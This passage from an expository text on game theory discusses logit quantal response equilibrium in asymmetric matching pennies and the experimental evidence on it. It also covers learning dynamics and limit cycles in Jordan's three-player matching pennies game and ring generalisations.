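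Each player's mix has to make the other player indifferent, so it depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's payoff from Top and Left is X and Column plays Left with probability q, Top is better than Bottom by Xq − 40, so q must equal 40/X. Raising X from 80 to 320 therefore changes Column's probability of Left from 1/2 to 1/8 and leaves Row's mix at 1/2. Goeree and Holt add that risk aversion cannot account for departures from Row's predicted mix. Column can receive only 40 or 80, so an even mix by Row makes Left and Right equally good whatever Column's attitude to risk.

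In this game, Nash equilibrium rules out what experimenters call the own-payoff effect, the tendency to choose an action more often when its payoff rises. Most people find this odd, because a prize four times as large ought to make Top more attractive.

### The logit equilibrium as noise falls

The logit equilibrium solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(320q − 40)/T)) and q = 1/(1 + exp((80p − 40)/T)).

The players' response curves slope in opposite directions, so there is one logit equilibrium at every temperature. When payoffs are in cents, the temperature T is also in cents. In the 80-or-40 version, T = 20 cents produces as much noise as T = 1 does when the stakes are ±1.

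| Temperature T (cents) | Precision λ = 1/T | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 83% | 37% |
| 33 | 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 52% | 13% |

Column's probability of playing Left falls steadily from 1/2 toward 1/8. Row's probability of playing Top rises from 1/2 to about 85%, then falls back to 1/2.

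At a very high temperature, Column plays Left almost half the time, which makes Top worth about 120 cents more than Bottom. Row barely reacts because the noise is so large. As the temperature falls, Row plays Top more often. But Column also responds more precisely, playing Right more often because Row favours Top, and this reduces Top's advantage. Below a temperature of about 33 cents, the advantage shrinks faster than the temperature does, and Row drifts back toward an even mix.

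The last part of the path has a simple approximation. Under the logit formula, Column plays Right seven times as often as Left only if Right pays T ln 7 more. Right's advantage is 80p − 40, so p must be about 1/2 + 0.024T. At a temperature of 5 cents this gives 62%, as in the table. Row must therefore favour Top slightly for a noisy Column to keep playing mostly Right.

Smooth best-response dynamics converge to this equilibrium from every starting point, by the same area argument as for matching pennies with equal stakes. If players learn by smooth fictitious play at a temperature of 10 cents, Row should end up playing Top 71% of the time, and more rounds at that temperature will not bring this frequency down to 50%. The own-payoff effect would disappear only if the noise faded with experience.

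### What people did when they played once

Goeree and Holt recruited undergraduates from economics classes at the University of Virginia in cohorts of ten, and paid them what they earned. Fifty students played each version of the game once, 25 in each role. They had already played ten rounds of a different game, but had no chance to learn in this one. In a third version, alongside the 80 and 320 versions, Row's payoff from Top and Left was 44.

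| Row's payoff from Top and Left | Top: Nash | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In the symmetric game, the 25 people split 13 to 12, as evenly as possible. In the other two games, almost all the row players chose the action that their own payoffs favored. Goeree and Holt conclude that the Nash prediction works in the symmetric game only by coincidence.

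The column players were probably not following the Nash equilibrium, although their choices were much closer to it than the row players' were. If Column knew that 96% of row players choose Top, the best response would be to play Right every time. Column players chose Right 84% of the time, which is better described as a noisy response to what the row players did.

It is also unclear why an equilibrium, logit or Nash, should describe people who play once and see no results. A simpler explanation is that Row expects Column to choose at random, notices that Top would then pay 180 cents on average and Bottom 60, and chooses Top. Column anticipates this and plays Right. Goeree and Holt discuss models of this kind, in which players reason about each other with more noise at each further step. Such models could explain why the row players' shift was so large, since Row doesn't anticipate Column's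 reaction, which limits the shift in a logit equilibrium.

### What people do after many rounds

Repeated play is a fairer test of equilibrium. Jack Ochs ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria* (1995), with an asymmetry similar to that of the 320 game. Goeree and Holt report that Ochs's row players still chose Top considerably more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds, and that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber replicated this in 2000. Goeree, Holt and a colleague found a weaker form of the same pattern in ten-round versions of the three Virginia games. Experience seems to shrink the own-payoff effect without removing it, which is what learning with persistent noise would predict.

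McKelvey and Palfrey used Ochs's data when they introduced quantal response equilibrium. A later experiment, *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, let people choose the probabilities directly in another two-action game with a unique mixed equilibrium. Play was still far from the Nash mix, so poor randomising alone doesn't explain the deviations. Quantal response equilibrium predicted the average choices well.

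Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, compared random pairing with matching each player against the average choice of the whole population. Nash mixes predicted behaviour relatively well in the second treatment. One possible reason is that a population average shows each player the opposing mix accurately, whereas players can learn little about it from a single opponent's choice.

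The largest of these experiments is Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. It had 864 students at the University of Bonn play one of 12 two-action games, all with a single, fully mixed Nash equilibrium. Groups of four row and four column players met in random pairs for 200 rounds, and saw the opponent's choice and payoff after each. There were 108 such groups. Selten and Chmura compared the Nash and logit equilibria with three alternatives:

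- **Action-sampling equilibrium:** each player remembers seven of the opponents' choices and plays the best response to that sample.
- **Payoff-sampling equilibrium:** each player remembers six payoffs from each action and picks the action with the larger total.
- **Impulse balance equilibrium:** after each round, a player who would have earned more from the other action feels an impulse toward it, equal to the payoff missed. In equilibrium the expected impulses in the two directions are equal. Payoffs below the level that the player could have secured for certain count as losses, and losses get double weight.

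These ideas also produce an own-payoff effect in the 320 game. Under action sampling, Row plays Top if at least one of the seven remembered choices was Left, because one in seven is more than the one in eight that makes Row indifferent. Column plays Left if at least four of seven were Bottom. Together these conditions give 68% for Top and 15% for Left. Impulse balance gives 73% and 27%. The logit equilibrium at a temperature of 10 cents gives 71% and 15%, almost the same as action sampling, which suggests that these theories can be hard to separate with data from a single game.

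Selten and Chmura chose their games partly to avoid this problem. Each of six constant-sum games is paired with a version in which Row gets a fixed bonus whenever Column plays Right, and Column gets one whenever Row plays Up. The bonus doesn't depend on a player's own action, so it cancels when the player compares the payoffs of their actions. Nash, logit and action-sampling equilibrium therefore predict the same behaviour in both games of a pair, while payoff sampling and impulse balance predict a difference.

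*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games* ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, logit equilibrium and Nash. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree found errors in the calculations, which they reported in *A Correction and Re-Examination of "Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games"*. After correcting them, they found Nash clearly the worst and the other four about equally good. They also argued that impulse balance benefits from its built-in loss aversion. On data from earlier experiments, payoff sampling, action sampling and logit equilibrium beat impulse balance once they too included loss aversion.

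Replying in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2 X 2 games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg accepted that the original paper contained computational errors, but they still ranked both sampling theories above logit equilibrium and held that impulse balance does at least as well. The two sides still disagree about whether logit is as good as its rivals, but neither defends Nash, so Nash's poor performance is the safest conclusion from the Bonn data.

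### Estimating a temperature

Researchers can't observe a player's temperature T, so they estimate it from choices, usually by maximum likelihood. They solve for the logit equilibrium at each T, calculate how probable the observed choices would be if people played that equilibrium, and choose the T that makes those choices most probable.

In the 320 game, 24 of 25 row players (96%) chose Top and 4 of 25 column players (16%) chose Left. The maximum-likelihood temperature is about 23 cents, where the equilibrium has 83% of row players choosing Top and 24% of column players choosing Left. At no temperature does the equilibrium share choosing Top exceed 85%.

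This misfit is weaker evidence against the logit equilibrium than it appears, because there were only 25 players per role. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the fit of the logit equilibrium with that of the observed frequencies gives a statistic of about 5.0, which rejects the equilibrium at the 5% level (cutoff 3.8) but not at the 1% level (cutoff 6.6).

Row's behaviour alone would not be enough to estimate the temperature. As the temperature falls, Row's share of Top rises and then falls, so a share of 74% fits a temperature of either 100 cents or 12 cents. Column's share of Left distinguishes the two because it falls continuously as the temperature falls, from 45% at 100 cents to 16% at 12 cents.

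A second method avoids solving for the equilibrium. It takes the opponents' observed frequencies as given and finds the temperature that would explain each player's response to them. Against column players who chose Left 16% of the time, Top paid 11.2 cents more than Bottom. Row players chose Top over Bottom at odds of 24 to 1, which implies a temperature of 11.2/ln 24, or 3.5 cents. For column players, Right paid 36.8 cents more than Left, and they chose Right at odds of 5.25 to 1, which implies a temperature of 22 cents. If everyone shared one temperature and played the equilibrium, the two temperatures should agree, apart from sampling error.

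Row's implied temperature is very sensitive to sampling error. If one more column player had chosen Left, it would have been 7.6 cents instead of 3.5. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) point out in a Bank of Canada working paper, *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, that this method carries the error in the estimated frequencies into every later step. The method's advantage is that in a game with several equilibria, the researcher need not decide in advance which one people are playing.

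### Does one temperature fit several games?

A temperature is much more useful if it carries over from one game to another. Selten and Chmura required a single value for all 12 of their games, because a model whose temperature must be refitted for each game can't predict behaviour in a new one.

*The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023, revised May 2026) fits a common temperature to the 320 and 44 games. At the best-fitting value, about 16 cents, the model predicts the column players' choices fairly well but the row players' choices badly, especially in the 44 game.

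| | Top, 320 game | Left, 320 game | Top, 44 game | Left, 44 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 96% | 16% | 8% | 80% |
| Logit, one temperature | 79% | 19% | 35% | 68% |
| Logit with a focal bonus | 95% | 18% | 8% | 81% |

Allowing a different temperature for each game would hardly help the logit equilibrium fit the data. In the 44 game, Row's predicted probability of playing Top falls and then rises as the temperature increases, but it never drops below about 35%. Only two of 25 row players chose Top. The likelihood-ratio statistic for this game alone is about 10, well above the 1% cutoff, so the 44 game is stronger evidence against the logit equilibrium than the more famous 320 game.

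Kovach and Tserenjigmid propose that players choose focal actions, those that stand out, more often than the actions' expected payoffs justify. Their focal quantal response equilibrium adds a fixed bonus to the payoff of each focal action and otherwise works like the ordinary logit equilibrium. If Top is focal in the 320 game and Bottom in the 44 game, a temperature of 24 cents and a bonus of 55 cents reproduce the data almost exactly (last row of the table).

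Kovach and Tserenjigmid use only the payoffs to determine which actions are focal, so one cannot explain behaviour simply by declaring the popular action focal. An action is focal if its maximum regret, the most a player could forgo by choosing it, is no higher than the average maximum regret across the player's actions. In the 320 game, Row's maximum regret is 40 cents for Top (if Column plays Right) and 280 for Bottom (if Column plays Left), so Top is focal. In the 44 game, it is 40 for Top and 4 for Bottom, so Bottom is focal. In the symmetric game, both actions have the same maximum regret, so both are focal and the bonus has no effect.

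The rule gets the direction right in all three games. The size of the bonus is harder to accept, since it is about five times Top's 11-cent advantage over Bottom against the observed column players.

Another possible explanation is that row and column players have different temperatures. The second estimation method puts Row's temperature at 3.5 cents in the 320 game and 2.0 cents in the 44 game, and Column's at 22 and 24 cents. The temperatures differ much more between roles than between games. With a temperature of about 3 cents for every row player and 23 cents for every column player, logit equilibrium predicts 98% Top and 16% Left in the 320 game, and 13% Top and 78% Left in the 44 game. This model has two parameters, the same number as the focal model with one common bonus.

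The model with separate temperatures and the focal model score almost the same on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better and each extra parameter adds two points. The scores are about 74 for separate temperatures, 73.4 for the focal model and 89.3 for a single temperature. We therefore can't tell from these two games whether Row's role makes an action stand out or makes people more precise. The second explanation is slightly harder to defend, since Row's payoffs in the 44 game are no larger than Column's.

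Attitudes to risk are another possible explanation. Kovach and Tserenjigmid calculate that the 320 data would fit if people valued a payoff of x as x to the power of 1.7, which means they like risk. However, Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an earlier matching-pennies experiment by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey that estimated the exponent at about 0.6, which means risk aversion. With that exponent, Top is the better choice only if Column plays Left more than 17% of the time. Column played it 16% of the time, so the row players' frequent choice of Top would be even harder to explain.

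Kovach and Tserenjigmid also apply their focal model to three attacker–defender games that Holt and Palfrey published in 2024. In one, 59% of row players chose an action that paid slightly less, on average, than the alternative, which cannot happen in a logit equilibrium with risk-neutral players. This is weak evidence for the focal model by itself, because the payoff gap was only about 0.03 in a game where losses ranged from 2 to 8, and it would change sign if the column players' share of Left rose from 33% to 34%. Stronger evidence is that the model, with the bonus included, fits all three games well using a single precision parameter.

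### Can any data refute quantal response equilibrium?

With so many possible repairs, the model may be able to fit any data. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that it can, unless one restricts the payoff shocks. Goeree and colleagues replied that reasonable shocks make the better action more likely to be chosen.

The 320 game shows how much that reply rules out. Suppose only that each player chooses the better action more than half the time, and mixes evenly when the two are equally good. Could Row play Top less than half the time? Bottom would have to be better, which requires Column to play Left less than one time in eight. But Column prefers Left when Row favours Bottom, and would play it more than half the time. So Row must play Top more than half the time, and Column must play Left between 1/8 and 1/2 of the time.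 (An even mix by Row would need q to be 1/8 and 1/2 at once.)

These limits allow 3/16 of the possible pairs of frequencies, so the data could have contradicted the theory in this game even without the logit formula. The observed frequencies, 96% and 16%, lie inside the limits and so are consistent with the theory. The data from the 44 game also lie inside the corresponding limits. The logit formula is much stricter because it allows only the points on a single curve, and the observed frequencies in both games are some way off it.

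Testing across games gives sharper results. If a person's tastes and shocks stay the same from game to game, then two games with the same difference in expected utility between the actions must produce the same choice probabilities. Haile and colleagues suggested using variation across games, and Hoelzemann and colleagues used it to build a test that assumes neither logit noise nor risk neutrality.

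In December 2022, 100 students in Vienna took part in the experiment. The game had the same structure as Goeree and Holt's, but one payoff of each player varied from 10 to 48 while the others stayed at 8 or 16. Each student played 200 rounds in a fixed role, with changing opponents and payoffs.

Row and Column players both showed a clear own-payoff effect, although Nash equilibrium predicts none. For a player starting from an even mix, an extra 10 units on their own variable payoff raised the probability of choosing the corresponding action by about 7 percentage points for Row and 13 for Column.

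The data also rejected the logit formula. Very small and very large shocks were both more common in the estimates than under logit noise, and moderate ones were less common. Students tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more. A bias of this kind could have increased the share choosing Top in the 320 game, but it can't explain why nearly everyone chose Bottom in the 44 game.

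For individual students, the verdict depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What the test assumes | Share of students for whom it rejects quantal response |
|---|---|
| Logit noise and risk neutrality | 70% |
| Only one of the two | about 50% |
| Neither | 30% |

Even the 30% figure is probably too high, because in simulations with 200 rounds per person, the flexible test wrongly rejected between 8% and 13% of players who followed a quantal response, when the target was 5%.

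For the whole group, the test rejected quantal response equilibrium under every set of assumptions. But with 10,000 choices in each role, a test can detect very small departures from the theory. So Hoelzemann and colleagues also measured how closely the predictions fit the data, on a scale where random choice scores zero and the best possible description of the data scores 100%. The versions with flexible noise scored above 90%. The ordinary logit version scored lower, but still far above Nash equilibrium.

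Logit fails for a group partly because people differ. Russell Golman showed in 2011 that a population of logit players with different temperatures does not behave, on average, like a single logit player at any temperature. A mixture of careful and careless people produces the same excess of small and large errors that appears in the Vienna data. A temperature fitted to pooled data may therefore describe no individual, even if it predicts the averages reasonably well. But differences between people can't be the whole explanation, because logit noise combined with risk neutrality also fails for most students individually.

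### Noise in beliefs

In a logit equilibrium, players' beliefs about their opponents are correct. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested this by asking people what they believed. Their games were again matching pennies with one unusual payoff for Row, which took six values. Subjects stated a belief about the opponent and chose an action several times for each game, and never saw any results.

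Subjects' behaviour was consistent with some of the theory's assumptions. They chose an action more often when its expected payoff, given their stated beliefs, rose. When opponents' behaviour changed between games, subjects' beliefs also changed in the same direction.

But the beliefs were not correct on average, and the bias depended on the role. Row players' guesses were only slightly too close to 50–50. Column players made much larger errors. They expected nearly all row players to chase the unusual payoff when it was large and avoid it when it was small, while the row players stayed fairly close to an even mix. The row players in Virginia did behave as extremely as these column players expected.

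The row players made a different kind of mistake. In every game, they chose the action with the lower expected payoff more than half the time over some range of beliefs. In that range, the action with the higher expected payoff was also more likely to pay nothing. No logit response to stated beliefs can produce this pattern at any temperature. Friedman and Ward attribute it to diminishing returns, with each extra unit of payoff worth less to the subject than the one before.

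To see which kind of noise mattered more, they calculated how people would have played without each. In the first calculation, everyone chose the best response to their own noisy stated beliefs. In the second, everyone had correct beliefs but chose noisily, as in a quantal response equilibrium. Neither matched the data well, though the first came closer for Column and the second for Row.

This makes an estimated temperature harder to interpret. If Column chooses the worse action because of a wrong belief about Row, a researcher who sees only the choices will count it as noise and report a higher temperature. Wrong beliefs might also explain part of the gap between the roles in the Virginia data, although nobody asked those students what they believed.

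Noisy belief equilibrium, which Evan Friedman developed in 2019, puts all the noise into beliefs instead. Players choose a best response to a random guess about the opponent that is right on average. An advantage is that its predictions, unlike those of the logit equilibrium, do not change when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number. If everyone's payoffs in the 320 game were four times as large and the temperature stayed at 50 cents, the logit equilibrium would move from 83% Top and 37% Left to 75% and 17%. Friedman argues that a quantal response model noisy enough to explain the deviations from Nash within single games, such as those McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber recorded, reacts too strongly to changes of scale.

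Noisy belief equilibrium also has a serious flaw, because it predicts that people never choose an action that is bad under every possible belief, and in many experiments some people do. Friedman and Ward conclude that a good model needs noise in both actions and beliefs. The drawback is that such a model can fit a wide range of choices in games like these, and testing it properly requires data on beliefs as well as actions.

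## Matching pennies with three players

In two-player matching pennies, players who learn gradually always converge to the only logit equilibrium. Jordan's three-player version (1993) also has only one logit equilibrium at every temperature, but below T = 1/2, players who use smooth fictitious play converge to it with probability zero.

Each of the three players shows Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins by matching player 2, player 2 wins by matching player 3, and player 3 wins by showing a different side from player 1. They can't all win, because if player 1 matches player 2 and player 2 matches player 3, then player 3 has matched player 1 and loses. Of the eight possible outcomes, six have two winners and one loser. In the other two (Heads–Tails–Heads and Tails–Heads–Tails), everybody loses.

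In each of the six outcomes only the loser wants to switch, and the switch turns a different player into the loser. Writing H and T for the sides that players 1, 2 and 3 show, the outcomes therefore form a loop:

HHT → HTT → TTT → TTH → THH → HHH → HHT.

### One equilibrium at every temperature

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of Heads, and let R be the logit response of a player who wants to match, as in the two-player game. A logit equilibrium solves

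p₁ = R(p₂), p₂ = R(p₃) and p₃ = 1 − R(p₁).

Substituting the third equation into the second, and the result into the first, gives

p₁ = R(R(1 − R(p₁))).

When p₁ rises, 1 − R(p₁) falls, and because the two outer responses are increasing, the whole right side falls too. As with two players, it therefore equals p₁ exactly once, at p₁ = 1/2, and the other two probabilities are then also 1/2. Benaïm and Hirsch use this composition for a ring of any size, with one mismatcher and much more general noise.

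It matters only whether the number of mismatchers is odd or even. For example, swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" for player 2 turns Jordan's game into one in which all three players want to mismatch, without changing anyone's incentives.

### Where the equilibrium loses stability

Let xᵢ = pᵢ − 1/2. Near the equilibrium, the smooth best-response dynamics are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + λx₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + λx₃

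dx₃/dt = −x₃ − λx₁.

The eigenvalues μ satisfy (μ + 1)³ = −λ³. One is −1 − λ, which is always negative, and the other two are −1 + λ/2 ± i(√3/2)λ. The real part of this pair is positive when λ exceeds 2, so the equilibrium is stable for T above 1/2 and unstable below.

With two players, the real part is −1 at every temperature, because the players' pulls on each other cancel. In Jordan's game, player 1 reacts to player 2, but player 2 does not care what player 1 does, so nothing cancels. The squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate

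−2(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + 2λ(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₃),

and in the worst directions the second term equals λ times the squared distance. It outweighs the first as soon as λ passes 2.

The argument about areas also fails to rule out cycles with three players. The divergence is −3, so any volume of starting points shrinks. But a closed loop in three dimensions encloses no volume, so the shrinking does not prevent play from settling into one.

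As T falls through 1/2, the equilibrium loses stability in a Hopf bifurcation: two complex eigenvalues cross from negative to positive real part, and a small cycle appears around the equilibrium. Just below the critical temperature, each probability swings approximately √((λ − 2)/λ³) either side of one half, where λ = 1/T. At T = 0.49, this is 7 percentage points.

At very low temperatures the cycle approaches that of exact best response, which has six stages of equal length. Each player's probability moves away from one half for two stages and returns in the third. If each stage lasts τ and u = exp(−τ), the return to one half requires u(2 − u²) = 1, which gives u = 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. A full cycle therefore takes 2.9 units of time, and each probability swings between 19% and 81%.

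In this limit, the players' current choices cycle through the six outcomes, so two of the three players win in every round. At the equilibrium, an average of only 1.5 players win, so the group does better when play does not reach equilibrium.

Some starting points still lead to the equilibrium. If players 1 and 3 begin with the same probability of Heads and player 2 begins with that probability of Tails, they keep this symmetry and converge at any temperature. But any deviation from the symmetry, however small, grows.

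### Does the cycle depend on the payoffs?

The cycle does not depend on equal stakes, although they make the calculation easier. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) draw an arrow from one outcome to another whenever a single player can make that move without losing by it. In Jordan's game, no arrow leaves the loop of six outcomes. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that any loop of this kind is stable under exact best response, so only the direction of each player's preferences matters, not the size of the payoffs. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game mostly relied on symmetry or on payoffs of 0 and 1.

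Loops of four outcomes, as in two-player matching pennies, are a special case in which the players can cycle through the outcomes forever while their average play still converges to the Nash equilibrium.

The same loop is stable under the replicator dynamics, in which an action becomes more common in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the player's average. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown this for one family of payoffs, where they also found that the players can earn far more on the loop than at the equilibrium.

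### Longer rings

Now let n players stand in a ring. Each wants to match the next, except the last, who wants to mismatch the first. The eigenvalues solve (μ + 1)ⁿ = −λⁿ, so

μ = −1 + λ·exp(i(2k + 1)π/n), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The largest real part is −1 + λ cos(π/n), and the equilibrium loses stability at λ = 1/cos(π/n), or T = cos(π/n).

| Players | Critical temperature | Critical precision λ | Time for one lap at the critical temperature |
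|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | infinite | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 19.3 |

The cosine comes from the lag in each player's adjustment. Suppose that all the players' probabilities oscillate at the same frequency. A player who adjusts gradually toward a moving target lags behind it, and the longer the lag, the smaller the player's swing. For the oscillation to persist, the lags must add up to half a cycle, or π, because the mismatcher's reversal supplies the other half. Each player must then lag by π/n, which multiplies the swing by λ cos(π/n). If this factor is below 1, the oscillation dies out.

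With two players, each would have to lag a quarter cycle behind their target to sustain an oscillation. A player who adjusts gradually lags that far only if the target oscillates infinitely fast, and then the player's own strategy doesn't oscillate. Two-player matching pennies is therefore stable at every temperature. In a long ring, each player needs to lag only slightly, so the oscillation loses little amplitude and a gain just above 1 is enough for instability.

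Biologists and engineers call this threshold the secant criterion, since 1/cos is the secant. Arcak and Sontag (2007), in *A Passivity-Based Stability Criterion for a Class of Interconnected Systems*, review it for loops of chemical reactions in which the end product slows down the first step. The criterion also applies when players have different temperatures: the equilibrium is stable if the product of the gains is below (1/cos(π/n))ⁿ, which is 8 for three players. One noisy player can therefore keep the equilibrium stable when the other two have low temperatures. For example, if player 3 has a temperature of 2, the others can go down to 1/4 before the equilibrium becomes unstable.

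Stability near the equilibrium does not rule out a cycle further away, but Arcak and Sontag report a version of the criterion that guarantees convergence from every starting point. It applies when the bound holds for the steepest slope of each response, not only for the slope at equilibrium. In this game the logit response is steepest at the equilibrium probability of one half, so the two conditions are the same. Players with equal temperatures therefore converge from every starting point when T > cos(π/n).

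### What happens under smooth fictitious play

The shrinking steps of smooth fictitious play prevent cycles in the two-player game, but not in Jordan's three-player game when T < 1/2, because even continuous adjustment then leads away from the equilibrium.

Benaïm and Hirsch proved this for general noise. They describe the noise by the density fᵢ of the difference between the shocks to player i's two payoffs. The higher the density at zero, the more often a small payoff advantage decides the choice. In this game, the gain at equilibrium is 4fᵢ(0). With logit noise, the difference between the shocks has a logistic distribution with density λ/4 at zero, so the gain is λ, as before.

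They proved that the frequencies of play have zero probability of converging to the equilibrium if the noise is small enough to make it unstable. For three players, this means f₁(0)f₂(0)f₃(0) > 1/8, which with logit noise and equal temperatures is λ > 2. (The eigenvalues in their proof have angles of 2kπ/n, which would belong to a ring without a mismatcher. The angles (2k + 1)π/n follow from the minus sign in the last player's equation, and agree with their remark that one of the three eigenvalues is negative and two are complex.)

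The first part of the proof uses a theorem by Robin Pemantle. Because players keep choosing at random, their record of play keeps shifting slightly in every direction, including those in which deviations from the equilibrium grow. The record cannot stay on the few paths that lead into the equilibrium.

To find where the record goes instead, Benaïm and Hirsch renamed player 2's actions so that every player wants to mismatch. All paths of the renamed dynamics approach a single curved surface, on which the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem applies as it does in the plane. If the noise also has an analytic distribution, as logit noise does, there are finitely many cycles on this surface and the record approaches one of them with probability one. They did not prove that there is only one cycle. For larger rings with an odd number of players, they showed that an attracting cycle exists and that the record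 approaches it with positive probability.

The cycle shows up in the overall frequencies of play, not just in the order of recent moves. Each unit of time in the differential equation multiplies the number of rounds played by 2.7, so at low temperature each lap multiplies it by about 18. A lap that starts at round 100 ends around round 1,800, and the next ends around round 32,000. The frequencies keep swinging by the same amount, but each swing takes more rounds than the last.

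Just below the critical temperature, players who start near the equilibrium can also take extremely long to leave it. A small deviation grows in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power λ/2 − 1. At T = 0.4, the number of rounds must increase 10,000-fold for the deviation to grow tenfold.

Benaïm and Hirsch's second theorem applies when the noise is more diffuse. With three players, the record converges to the equilibrium with probability one if every noise density stays below 1/2 for all payoff differences between −2 and 2, the full range possible in this game. The logistic density is highest at zero, where it equals λ/4, so with logit noise the condition is λ < 2.

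The proof is by contradiction. Assume that a cycle surrounds the starting points that lead to the equilibrium. Volumes shrink at a rate of exactly 3. With densities below 1/2, no deviation can shrink faster than that, so the direction leading off the surface cannot account for all of the shrinking. Some of it must happen along the surface, so the cycle attracts nearby paths. This contradicts the assumption, under which paths just inside the cycle lead to the equilibrium.

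For three logit players with the same temperature, the two theorems leave only T = 1/2 undecided, but they leave a gap for other kinds of noise. Benaïm and Hirsch asked what happens in that gap, and whether convergence and non-convergence could both have positive probability in the same game.

The global secant criterion covers some of the remaining cases. If each player's density is highest at zero, the record converges whenever the product of the three densities at zero is below 1/8, even if one of them is above 1/2.

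If the densities peak elsewhere, the answer to the second question appears to be yes. Suppose the shock difference is usually close to +0.1 or −0.1 and rarely close to zero. Payoff advantages much smaller than 0.1 then hardly affect anyone's choice, so the equilibrium is stable. Larger advantages almost always decide the choice, so play that starts far from the equilibrium follows nearly the same cycle as exact best response. Both the equilibrium and the cycle attract nearby play, and another of Benaïm and Hirsch's theorems then implies that the record has a positive chance of ending at either. Arcak and Sontag simulated a three-part loop in which a stable equilibrium also coexists with a cycle because the response is steeper away from the equilibrium.

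### Players who learn at different speeds

Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, found a way to reach the equilibrium at any positive temperature. Their players adjust at different rates, and the ratio between any two rates grows without limit as the game goes on. The slowest player then looks almost stationary to the others, who have time to settle on their logit responses. If player 1 is the slowest, the dynamics reduce to

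dp₁/dt = R(R(1 − R(p₁))) − p₁.

The first term on the right is the decreasing function from the uniqueness proof. It lowers p₁ when p₁ is above one half and raises p₁ when p₁ is below one half, so play converges.

A fixed ratio between the rates is enough for local stability. If the first player adjusts r times as fast as the second, and the second r times as fast as the third, the equilibrium is locally stable when (r + 1 + 1/r)² > 1 + λ³. With equal speeds (r = 1), this again gives λ < 2. At T = 1/4, r has to be at least about 7, and at T = 0.1 at least about 31. Differences that large seem unlikely to arise by chance among similar players, so unequal speeds are more useful for designing learning algorithms than for explaining how people might reach equilibrium.

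### Do more players always make learning less stable?

Later work on games with many players mostly studies Boltzmann Q-learning. In the ring, the Q-learning equilibrium loses stability at the same temperature, T = cos(π/n). *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) simulates a three-player Mismatching Pennies game, in which Q-learning with enough noise reached an equilibrium from all starting points.

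*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) cites early findings that, for games in general, chaos becomes more likely as players are added and the temperature needed to guarantee convergence rises with their number. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports the same tendency in numerical experiments, even after rescaling the temperature for the size of the game.

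In those games, everyone's payoff depends on everyone else. Hussain and colleagues instead place the players on a network in which each interacts only with neighbours. They prove that Q-learning converges to a unique logit equilibrium if every temperature exceeds

½ × (largest number of neighbours) × σ,

where σ measures how far the interactions between neighbours are from zero-sum. In the ring with one mismatcher, each player has two neighbours and σ is 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence above T = 2 for any number of players. That is a cautious bound, since the true threshold never exceeds 1, but it correctly implies that lengthening the ring does not make the required noise grow without limit.

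If every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, σ is zero and Q-learning converges at any positive temperature. If player 2 in Jordan's game also won whenever player 1 lost to player 2, and likewise for the other pairs, the players' effects on each other would again cancel, and the equilibrium would be stable with any number of players. The instability in Jordan's game therefore comes from its one-way incentives, which can form a ring only when there are at least three players.

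Another three-player game separates these effects. *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2024) describes a game in which players interact only if they choose the same action. When they do, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The parameter β is the difference between the winner's and the loser's payoff, and α is how much more a player gets when all three choose the same action than when choosing alone. Fujimoto and colleagues study learning without noise, which can circle the equilibrium, converge to it or move away from it.

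Adding logit noise to the two-action version of the game gives a pair of eigenvalues with real part −1 − α/(4T). When α is negative, the even mix, in which each player chooses each action with probability 1/2, is unstable below T = −α/4, whatever the value of β. Increasing β, which raises the stakes of the three-way rivalry, makes play rotate faster but does not by itself push it away from the equilibrium.

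### Experiments with people

Researchers have also used Jordan's game to test whether people can learn a mixed equilibrium. Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994), in *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, had subjects play a version whose equilibrium is unstable under a simple learning rule. The subjects' average play was consistent with the equilibrium when they could see everyone's past actions, even if they did not know the other players' payoffs, but not when they lacked both kinds of information.

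Later reports found less evidence of equilibrium play among uninformed players. In *Learning to Be Unpredictable*, Mukherji and Runkle (2000) found that people played the equilibrium when they had full information about payoffs and actions, but not when they had to infer the other players' payoffs from those players' actions. The findings are consistent only for the best-informed groups, for whom Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000) could not reject equilibrium play.

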